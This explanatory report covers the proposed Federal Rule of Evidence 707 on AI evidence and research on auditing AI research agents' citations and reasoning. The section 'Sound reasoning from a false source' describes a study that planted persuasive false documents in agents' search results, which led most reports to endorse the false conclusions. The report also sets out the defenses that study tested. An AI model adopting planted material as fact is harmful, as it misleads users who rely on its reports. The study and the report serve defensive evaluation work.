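- **It should not depend on Rule 702.** Some critics wanted separate standards for AI. The committee replied that the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

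Roth's answer about backfiring is correct but incomplete, because a rule that sets out how to do something can still make people more likely to try it. On timing, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because the witness had searched only for generative AI, and facial recognition usually isn't generative.

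In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts and preferred one that made these changes:

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | Produced by "artificial intelligence", with a definition taken from a 2020 statute |
| Simple scientific instruments | Exempt | No exemption |
| Rule 702's requirements | Cross-reference | Written out in full |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required, except in "exceptional circumstances" |
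| Notice to the other side | Only in the committee note | Required by the rule |

Under the accompanying note, a judge would usually consider whether the training data was representative of the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar enough circumstances, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. The first two questions are about fit. The Copilot calculation in *Weber* would have failed on reproducibility.

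The committee did not send the redraft out for public comment. It decided to consult technology experts and lawyers first, at its autumn meeting. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of that October symposium as deciding whether rules on AI evidence and deepfakes are needed and, if so, how to write them.

Rule 707 has not become law. Any revised version would have to go through public comment again, and in May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The headline of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* suggests that opposition has continued.

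The proposed rule would not have applied to the *Celsius* report or 3M's, because an expert presented each one.

### Whether validation tests can replace a witness

The exception in the May redraft is a compromise between commenters who wanted the rule always to require an expert and those who thought unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable without one. In such tests, someone runs the system on many cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. In its note, the committee accepts that convincing tests and objective studies might sometimes be enough, but it expects that parties will ordinarily need an expert.

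Supporters of testing point out that questioning a witness is a poor way to find some faults. If a facial recognition program makes more mistakes with older faces, the officer who ran it may not know. Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, argues that the rules give litigants too few ways to scrutinize information whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. *Beyond Cross-Examination* criticizes the law's "irrational insistence" on live witnesses and supports letting opponents examine a standardized process directly.

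A model still needs to be tested when an expert uses it. In a 2022 case over a data breach at Marriott, an expert fed data into a set of algorithms and "click[ed] 'Go'". The court found this insufficient because only the expert's untested opinion supported the claim that the model could be applied reliably to the case.

But a test result still has to fit the case. Suppose tests show that a face-matching program wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A match is strong evidence if the police compared one suspect with one photograph. But if they searched a million photographs, they should expect about 100 false matches, so a match alone is much weaker evidence. The error rate is the same in both situations, so someone has to tell the court which kind of comparison the police made and explain why it matters.

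LCJ, whose members include defense lawyers, asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. The May redraft only partly addresses this, because a party would ordinarily need an expert to persuade the judge that the evidence is reliable, but might then present it to the jury without one. The committee concedes this is a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

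The court cases suggest that testing the software and questioning the expert reveal different faults. No study of the software's accuracy could have shown that the *Celsius* expert had not opened his sources. In *Weber*, questioning showed that the witness could not defend his figure, but the judge had to rerun the calculation to learn that Copilot's answers varied. The committee's preference for having an expert in most cases therefore seems sensible, as long as the expert also presents test results.

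Research agents are harder to validate than face-matching programs. Testers know whether two photographs show the same person, but often nobody knows the right answer to a question like whether a hospital should adopt a four-day week. A user can ask the agent why it gave more weight to one study than another, which is impossible with most software. But the agent's reply is newly generated text that may not describe what produced the report, so the user still has to check the explanation against the sources.

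### Jeffrey Bellin's alternative: treat AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. He thinks the expert rules are the wrong place to do it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of his forthcoming article. In his example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. If a human informant had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it, because witnesses usually can't repeat someone else's statement as proof that it is true.

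Under Bellin's proposal, the party offering what ChatGPT told the officer would have to find an exception that lets it in, whereas at present the opponent has to find a reason to exclude it. Bellin says the existing framework is "surprisingly well-suited" to separating AI evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered hearsay law and thought it probably didn't apply to AI statements. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the absent speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts exclude much hearsay because nobody can question the speaker, so the same problem with AI is a reason for caution about its statements and doesn't show that courts should exempt them from the hearsay rule.

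A more serious difficulty is that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker, as the law school blog Haub Advocacy points out. Courts may admit an "excited utterance", for instance, because someone still shocked by an event has had little chance to invent a story. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI system, which doesn't experience shock. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth had earlier criticized courts for forcing machine output into existing categories, including hearsay, and called the results "intellectually incoherent".

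Bellin's proposal would probably work well for the officer and ChatGPT, since no traditional exception seems to fit and the court would exclude the statement. It would help less with a well-tested program whose results a jury ought to hear. The most likely route for that evidence is Rule 807, the residual exception, which admits hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply it, a judge would have to ask how the program works, how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone has tested it on similar cases. Rule 707 would require largely the same questions.

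## Audits that compare AI statements with their sources

Checking every citation in a long AI report by hand can take hours, so several research groups have automated the job. Their audits are good at finding citations that don't support the sentence they follow. They are much less useful for checking a conclusion that combines several sources, because they usually compare one sentence with one source at a time.

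A typical audit has four steps:

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Link each claim to the sources that the report cites for it.
3. Fetch the text of each source.
4. Decide whether the source supports the claim. An AI judge usually does this, because one audit can involve tens of thousands of comparisons.

### DeepTRACE and its two matrices

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, recorded the results of these steps in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites. The factual-support matrix marks which sources actually support it, whether or not the report cites them there. For the report on the hospital's four-day week, the two grids together would look like this:

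| Statement | Software study | Nurse survey | Ward record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the software firms rose 8% | Cited, supports | | |
| Nurses expected to be less tired | | Cited, supports | |
| One ward treated more patients | | | Cited, supports |
| A four-day week will raise the hospital's output by 8% | Cited | Cited | Cited |

Three of DeepTRACE's eight measures come straight from these grids:

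- **Citation accuracy** is the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number of citations. Here it is 3/6, or 50%.
- **Citation thoroughness** is the same number divided by all the cells where a source supports a statement. Here it is 3/3, or 100%.
- **Unsupported statements** is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. Here it is 1/4, or 25%.

Two more measures are the share of listed sources that the report never cites and the share in the smallest set that would still support every supported statement. The other three concern the answer as a whole. The first is the share of statements that help answer the question. The other two apply to debate questions. An answer counts as one-sided if it has no statements on one side of the debate, and as overconfident if it is one-sided and its tone gets the highest of five confidence ratings.

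Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to four AI search engines and five research agents. Of these, 168 were debate questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had supplied the rest. The research agents' results, from August 2025, varied enormously:

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5) | You.com | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
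| Overconfident answers | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0% | 11.2% |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

ChatGPT's agent did best on most of these measures. GPT-5 was the default AI judge, but bias in the agent's favor probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5's ordinary web search scored only 31.4% on citation accuracy.

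Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements, of which the judge considered only about seven relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, a typical report had almost none that were supported, yet more than half of its citations were accurate. Most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, which seems odd for a category meant mainly for introductions and pleasantries. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text.

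The judge's verdicts on support were also only moderately reliable. On 100 comparisons that people checked, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels was 0.62. If both had found support in half of the cases, this would equal a kappa of 0.62, and they would have disagreed on 19 of the 100.

One-sidedness comes closest to measuring whether an answer weighed the evidence. But the debate questions were slanted. Asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, for example, invites a one-sided answer. The test for balance is also easy to pass, because an answer needs only one opposing sentence, and ChatGPT's reports averaged 142 statements.

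### Links that work but don't support the claim

Citations can look much better than they are. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave each citation three separate pass-or-fail scores. The first is whether the link opens, the second whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and the third whether the page supports the facts in the claim. A claim fails the third test if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. They tested 14 models on 130 research questions. These five, none of them among today's best, show the range:

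| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims. A reader who clicked on a few of the citations would find working links to relevant pages and might reasonably stop checking.

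More searching made the models' statements less likely to be supported by their sources. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, its score for supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload and suggest that a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up their contents.

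That is plausible, but part of the fall may come from how the audit works. Suppose a report says that trials in Spain and Iceland both found a benefit, and cites one study from each country. The audit judges each citation separately, so a strict judge could fail both because each study covers only one country. An agent that reads more sources probably writes more sentences like this. The audit also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may include the report's own reasoning. The third score therefore probably reflects both misreported facts and inferences, some of them sound.

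Different audits can produce very different scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, well above Onweller and colleagues' figures, though the models also differed. According to the same study, 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented, and audits overestimate reliability if they assume every address is real. DeepTRACE has a similar problem because it left out the roughly 15% of pages it couldn't open, which would include any invented addresses.

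### Why a conclusion from several sources can escape

In the hospital example, DeepTRACE's method flagged the bad conclusion because no source supports it. But if the report had carefully concluded that a four-day week might be worth a trial on several wards, a strict judge would have given that statement the same marks, because none of the three sources contains it either. The audit can show that a sentence goes beyond each of its sources, but not whether going beyond them is justified.

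The bad conclusion could also score higher than it should. Removing the three citations from that sentence would raise the report's citation accuracy from 50% to 100%. A lenient judge might also find "8%" in the software study and accept the sentence as it stands.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If one source gives a city's population and another gives average spending per person, a report can multiply them to get total spending. Someone who checks the sources one at a time would call that total unsupported, even though it follows from the two together. The First Circuit faulted the trial judge in *Milward* for much the same mistake.

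*CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark for scientific briefings, identifies the same gap in earlier research. Checking a fixed claim or requiring a model to cite its sources does not test whether a newly written conclusion has the right strength and scope.

### Tracing uncited claims with DEER

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, addressed part of this problem by checking claims that have no citation of their own. In their example, a report cites a source for the claim that multi-junction solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. Two uncited claims follow: that the gain comes from layering different semiconductors, and that it will reduce the land solar farms need. A language model identifies the earlier sentences that each claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations:

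sources to check = the claim's own citations + the citations of every earlier sentence it depends on

DEER therefore checks both claims against the source for the 45% figure. The report also states that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, but nothing earlier in the report supports this claim, so DEER labels it as having no source.

The claim about land relies on much the same kind of inference as the hospital report. A cell that performs well in a laboratory might be too expensive for a solar farm, just as a schedule that suits a software firm might not suit a ward. DEER traces the claim to the laboratory result, so a grader can see exactly which step needs to be justified. But DEER then checks only whether the source supports the claim. If the source never mentions land, the claim should fail even if the reasoning is good.

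The tracing can also miss claims. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types and check three against sources. The other three types include structural statements and claims internal to the report, and the report's main conclusion could easily be among them. In the configuration they chose for large-scale use, the model recovered 91% of the claims that human annotators identified. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed claims and false alarms, was 79 out of 100 for separating checkable claims from the rest.

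DEER scores reasoning separately, with a rubric, and its results suggest that a report's sourcing can improve without its reasoning improving. Adding web search to Claude Opus 4.5 raised its score for information integrity from 2.27 to 6.92 out of 10, but lowered its score for sound analysis from 5.70 to 5.14. GPT-5.2's scores moved in the same directions, though its analysis score fell only from 6.21 to 6.05.

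Han and colleagues also tested how well five AI judges agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, discounts chance agreement. Alpha was 0.46 when the judges rated each report's overall quality. It fell to 0.33 when they used a detailed rubric, and rose to 0.55 when experts added notes on what a good answer to each question should contain. Splitting a judgment into small criteria evidently doesn't make graders agree if they lack the knowledge to apply them.

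### CompareDR's rule about missing premises

In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went further by asking a model to map each report's argument before judging it. The model links premises to conclusions and notes whether each conclusion needs a given premise or only gains some support from it.

The map records the report's argument but doesn't assess it. When a claim seems important enough to verify, a second model compares it with the text of the sources. The model's instructions allow several pieces of evidence to support a claim jointly, but include the rule "do not infer missing premises". This check would solve the spending problem, since the population and the average are enough together. It should also fail the hospital report, because none of that report's three sources shows that hospitals respond to a shorter week the way software firms do.

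The rule corrects for graders' tendency to supply a missing connection. People often do this without noticing when they read a confident conclusion after a relevant study, and language models probably do the same. But applied literally, the rule would reject nearly every ordinary argument. Even Toulmin's argument about Harry would fail unless a source also explained nationality law. Graders still need a way to distinguish unstated premises that everyone in the field accepts from those that need defending.

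In one of CompareDR's case studies, a Gemini report described the operating conditions of a spinning cone column, a machine for removing alcohol from wine. It cited a real study, but the study was about GoLo, a different technology that works under different conditions. A check for topical relevance would probably have passed the citation because both technologies remove alcohol from wine. After verification found the mismatch, the report's score on one evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

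The overall benefit of verification is less clear. CompareDR's evaluator agreed with a human reviewer about which of two reports was better in 69 of 80 pairs, and the total was the same with or without feedback from verification. Agreement was lowest on evidence, at 59%, compared with 79% on reasoning. Only one person reviewed the 80 pairs, so some of the disagreements could be that person's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found errors in the verification, such as lowering a score because a source was inaccessible.

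### Summaries that claim more than the paper

The gap between source and conclusion can open before an agent combines anything, when it summarizes a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

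| Change | Original | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| From the people studied to a general rule | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
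| From a finding to a recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach |

Each change is small enough that an AI judge could easily accept the summary as supported. Some are probably harmless, but others would matter to a doctor. According to one paper, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the conclusion it was summarizing did not mention safety.

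Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The researchers describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which slightly overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would imply about 55% for the AI summaries, which is less than three times as many.

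Asking for accuracy usually backfired. One prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The share of summaries with a broad conclusion rose in three of the four newer models tested with it, on a set of 100 medical abstracts of which only 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
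| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this explanation and tried only one wording. An instruction to keep the past tense and name the people studied might work better, because it tells the model what to do rather than what to avoid.

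In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but advises readers to treat its conclusions with some skepticism. One good reason for caution is that Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original wording and did not assess whether the broader claims were true or justified. Their percentages measure how often summaries made claims broader than the original, not how often they misled readers.

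The newest models in the study date from March 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. The closest evidence is mixed. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, examined 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models, but that category includes more than overgeneralization. In *CalBrief*, an explicit policy for matching claims to the strength of the evidence made the conclusions systematically too cautious. Prompts can evidently make models' conclusions either too strong or too cautious.

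Research agents may make this problem worse because they summarize their material several times. Suppose each round of summarizing has a 25% chance of broadening a particular finding. After two rounds, the chance that it has been broadened at least once is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. The agent then draws its conclusion from the broader version, and an auditor checking the final report might see only a small difference in wording.

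### Sound reasoning from a false source

A report can also be wrong because a source is false, even if it describes its sources accurately and its conclusions follow from them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the last link by planting false documents among the search results of research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that argued for it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The documents contained no hidden instructions to the agent. The researchers then counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or rebutted it.

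No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one, across two open-source research systems that each ran on three different models. Planting more documents made little difference. Documents styled as papers persuaded the agents more often than social media posts did (61.0% against 37.5%). Timing had a larger effect, with the rate rising from 40.5% when the false material was there from the start to 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, perhaps because the agent had no time left to find contrary evidence.

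These agents may not have reasoned well, since a careful researcher would hesitate to base a conclusion on a single uncorroborated document. But a citation audit would probably miss the problem, because the planted document is relevant and supports exactly what the report claims.

The models could identify the false documents when asked to. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including the three that ran the agents, all classified it as misleading. Those three models still adopted many of the false conclusions when they encountered the documents during a longer task.

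Reminding the agents to verify their evidence helped, as did having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Without these defenses, 60% to 76% of reports in one of the two systems contained false conclusions, depending on the model. With both defenses, the rate fell to 15% for the best model but was still 62% for the worst. The checking agent searched the same documents as the first agent, so it could find the planted file again and treat it as confirmation.

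## ReportLogic: a rubric for whether conclusions follow

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rubric for the quality of a report's reasoning, which citation audits don't assess. Graders compare two AI reports on the same question and consider only their reasoning, not whether their facts are true.

Zhao and colleagues want a reader to be able to trace a report's argument, understand each step and verify the conclusions against the stated support. The rubric has a layer for each of these:

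| Layer | Dimension | What graders compare |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-Logic (tracing) | Task alignment and claim clarity | Does the report answer the question and take a clear position? |
| | Global coherence | Do the sections add up to one argument? |
| | Internal consistency | Do numbers, definitions and positions stay compatible? |
| Expositional-Logic (understanding) | Concept introduction and logical transition | Does background come before new ideas? |
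| | Local coherence | Does each paragraph build on the last? |
| Structural-Logic (verifying) | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Does specific, relevant evidence support the main claims? |
| | Warrants and causal reasoning | Does the report explain why the evidence supports the conclusion? |
| | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Does the report state uncertainty, conditions and exceptions? |

Only the Structural-Logic dimensions, which draw on Toulmin's model, test whether conclusions follow. The report on the hospital's four-day week would probably do well on the other five, since it answers the managers' question, takes a clear position and doesn't contradict itself. Graders also give an overall verdict, but no formula connects it to the eight dimensions. A well-organized report with a weak argument could therefore win overall.

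The evidence dimension combines sufficient facts and fit, which Rule 702 treats as separate requirements, so a reader can't tell from a single verdict which one a report lacks.

The warrants dimension also covers causal direction and jumps in the reasoning. It combines two questions, whether a report explains its inference and whether that explanation is good. The two courts in the acetaminophen litigation disagreed mostly about the second question.

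One of the paper's examples of qualifiers comes from a report on financial technology. The original described the "potential" creation of a new market infrastructure and mentioned significant challenges with scalability, regulation and energy use. In a version deliberately made worse, the creation was "inevitable" and only minor adjustments remained. The second version claimed much more on the same evidence.

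### From a general criterion to a specific question

A definition like "relevant evidence supports the main claims" leaves graders to decide which claims matter and how much evidence is enough. To make the definitions more specific, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet the user's question and both reports. For each dimension, the model wrote a comparison question, one example each of good and bad performance, and a hint about where to look.

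Suppose two reports argue that a carbon tax reduces emissions. The specific question is which report gives more concrete evidence, such as emissions data or country cases, and explains how that evidence justifies the claim. The good example cites data from particular countries and explains how the tax changes firms' incentives, while the bad example just states that the tax works. Under the hint, graders look for figures, studies, cases and explicit links between evidence and conclusion.

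For two versions of the hospital report, a question might be which one better explains why results from software firms should apply to wards that need nurses all night. This would help a grader a lot, because the question identifies the missing warrant. But the omissions graders notice would then depend largely on which questions the model writes.

The paper's example of a missing warrant comes from a report on the market for cell lysis devices, which break cells open so that laboratories can get at their contents. The report made the plausible claim that the expansion of the biomedical industry had driven demand for the devices. But it never explained which laboratory work was growing, why breaking cells open would slow that work down, or why laboratories would respond by buying more devices when their existing ones might have had spare capacity.

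Zhao and colleagues suggest writing out every step of the argument: a growing industry processes more samples, the samples need more lysis, existing devices can't keep up, and laboratories buy more. A reader could then check each step. But a report could invent the claim that existing devices can't keep up, and graders who set factual accuracy aside would have no reason to mark the report down.

### How far people agreed

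The project used 25 annotators, all with at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing. To test the rubric, three annotators compared a sample of 200 pairs of reports and chose the first, the second or a tie. They did this with no rubric, with the general definitions and with the specific questions. The chance agreement in the last column follows from the other two figures:

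| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General definitions | 78.7% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Specific questions | 81.7% | 0.71 | 37% |

Kappa nearly doubled with the general definitions, although raw agreement rose by less than nine points. Without a rubric, the annotators had concentrated their verdicts on fewer of the three options, which made chance agreement more likely. If chance agreement without a rubric had also been 36%, kappa would have been about 0.53. So about half of the increase in kappa reflects a change in how often annotators chose each verdict, and the rubric helped less than the kappa figures suggest.

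With the specific questions, raw agreement rose another three percentage points, or about 18 more matches in 600 comparisons between two annotators. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the annotators seem to have judged the same pairs under each condition.

Agreement varied by dimension:

| Dimension | Kappa, general definitions | Kappa, specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | 0.74 | 0.78 |
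| Warrants and causal reasoning | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Internal consistency | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| The other four | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

People agreed about warrants fairly well with only a general definition, and specific questions made no difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn the courts' "analytical gap" into a criterion. However, people may have agreed mainly about which report offered more explanation, rather than whether it was sound.

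Internal consistency did surprisingly badly, since contradiction seems like the most objective fault on the list. One reason may be that contradictions are hard to find in long reports. In one of the paper's examples, a report on China's social classes put 1%, 10% and 45% of households in three of the classes and 25% in the bottom four. It put another 80 million households in a separate class, which is also about 25% by the report's other figures. These add up to 106% before counting the richest class, but a grader would have to add them to notice. Another possible reason is that most pairs contain no contradiction, so annotators would mostly choose a tie, which lowers kappa. Zhao and colleagues don't give raw agreement for each dimension, so it is hard to tell which explanation matters more.

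None of these figures measures whether the verdicts are correct, because the majority's choice is treated as the right answer and there is no independent answer to check it against. Specific questions could even raise agreement by sending everyone to the same passage while everyone misses a worse flaw elsewhere.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' knowledge of a subject affected how they assessed research reports. ReportLogic's annotators were experienced in analytical writing and logical evaluation, but presumably few of them knew much about laboratory equipment, so they might accept a step that a specialist would reject.

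### LogicJudge and the off-the-shelf models

Human grading cost about $28 per pair of reports, so Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model, LogicJudge, to do it. Its training data came from the larger models o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept a comparison only if all three models gave the same verdict with the reports in either order.

They then tested LogicJudge and 16 other models on 1,572 pairs that people had judged. The questions came from existing research benchmarks and two question-and-answer sites, Zhihu in China and Quora. An AI judge got credit only if it matched the human verdict with the texts in both orders. This matters because some AI judges tend to favor the first text, and others the second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the size of this bias varies substantially between models. Even GPT-5.5, which Wu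 and colleagues chose for *CompareDR* partly because of its consistency, reversed its verdict in about 6% of comparisons when they swapped the reports.

| Judge | Research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
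| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |
| Majority vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 73.6% | 71.3% |

LogicJudge came first on all three sets, but it beat the best single off-the-shelf model by only one to three points. On the research benchmarks, the difference was one pair out of 102. Some of the other models scored inconsistently. GPT-4.1 fell to 34% on Quora, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on pairs with a clear winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0% on Zhihu but only 41.9% in its "thinking" mode, which reasons longer before answering.

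LogicJudge still failed to match people on about a quarter of the pairs. It may also have learned some mistakes in training, because requiring three models to agree on a verdict removes doubtful cases but keeps any error that all three make. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, found that AI judges agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. The AI judges were also too generous about the hardest step in the legal reasoning, deciding whether a restriction on someone's rights was proportionate. Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

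### Judges that repair the argument

For a harder test, Zhao and colleagues took 300 cases and had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter the report in each. Two annotators checked that every alteration did only what the researchers intended. Some alterations damaged one dimension and left the rest of the report nearly unchanged, for instance by removing the warrant from a causal chain. Others kept the argument and changed only its surface:

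- padding it with repetition
- adding headings and signposts
- adding cautious wording
- labelling existing statements as "evidence"
- spelling out existing causal links with words like "because" and "therefore"

Each judge compared the altered report with the original. If the alteration had damaged the argument, a judge failed if it preferred the altered version or called a tie. If only the surface had changed, a judge failed only if it preferred the altered version.

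The failure rates appear only in a chart, without exact numbers. If the researchers spread the 300 cases evenly over the eight kinds of damage and five surface changes, each of the 13 types had about 23 cases, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

DeepSeek-V3 missed damage in nearly every dimension, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was more likely than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro to miss absent warrants and broken links between sentences. But when o3 did lower a report's score, it was the best judge at lowering it only in the damaged dimension, so a misunderstanding of what a warrant is probably doesn't explain its misses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3 tends to fill in the missing step itself and then treat the argument as complete.

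A judge that does this is grading an argument the report never made. The majority in *EcoFactor* avoided this by declining to uphold David Kennedy's opinion on evidence he hadn't used.

The explanation is a guess based on o3's pattern of errors, but other researchers have seen AI judges do this. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe a proof that missed some cases. The judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, invented the missing justification and accepted the proof. The researchers found this kind of failure in all the models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In law, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models' most common error was to treat a conclusion as established when the premises left it open, apparently because the models added their own assumptions.

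Planted flaws can also have little effect on the scores of research reports. In *DREAM* (2026), circular arguments and unsupported claims lowered scores by an average of only about 9% under an existing AI scoring method, and some flawed reports outscored the sound ones. Scores fell by about 40% under DREAM's own method, which tests the reasoning directly.

Human graders fill gaps too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. One examiner gave it 1 for that reason. Another gave it 7, commenting that the provision was implicit, and a third gave it 8. Three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6, but their closer agreement doesn't show how many points the answer should have lost for the omission. In mathematics, however, where the rules about missing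 steps are stricter, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that human graders heavily penalized breaks in the reasoning that AI judges tended to treat leniently.

One solution is to use a checker that can't supply missing steps. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model translate each step of a logic puzzle into symbols and a conventional program decide whether it followed. This method matched human verdicts on about 95% of proofs, compared with 71% to 84% for AI judges. It is less suited to ordinary arguments. When *Know Your Limits* used formal solvers on legal reasoning, the solvers often found conclusions unproven because nobody had written down the obvious assumptions.

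Naik and colleagues found a more practical solution that uses this habit. In one prompt, they ask the judge to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any specific change. For AI reports, a grader could ask the judge to list every assumption it had to add before the conclusion followed. Someone who knows the field could then decide which of those assumptions the report should have defended. Simply telling a judge to be strict is less useful, because judges given the researchers' error-catching prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

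### The advantage of a longer report

Padding, which added restatement but no evidence or reasoning, misled the judges more consistently than any other surface change. LogicJudge resisted most of the other changes but was more vulnerable to this one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when two arguments are equivalent, repetition can make the support for a claim look easier to trace.

Human graders probably share some of this bias. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluated spoken conversations with AI, measured a bias toward longer responses of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. Human labels may therefore reward length too, and an AI judge trained to match them could learn to do the same.

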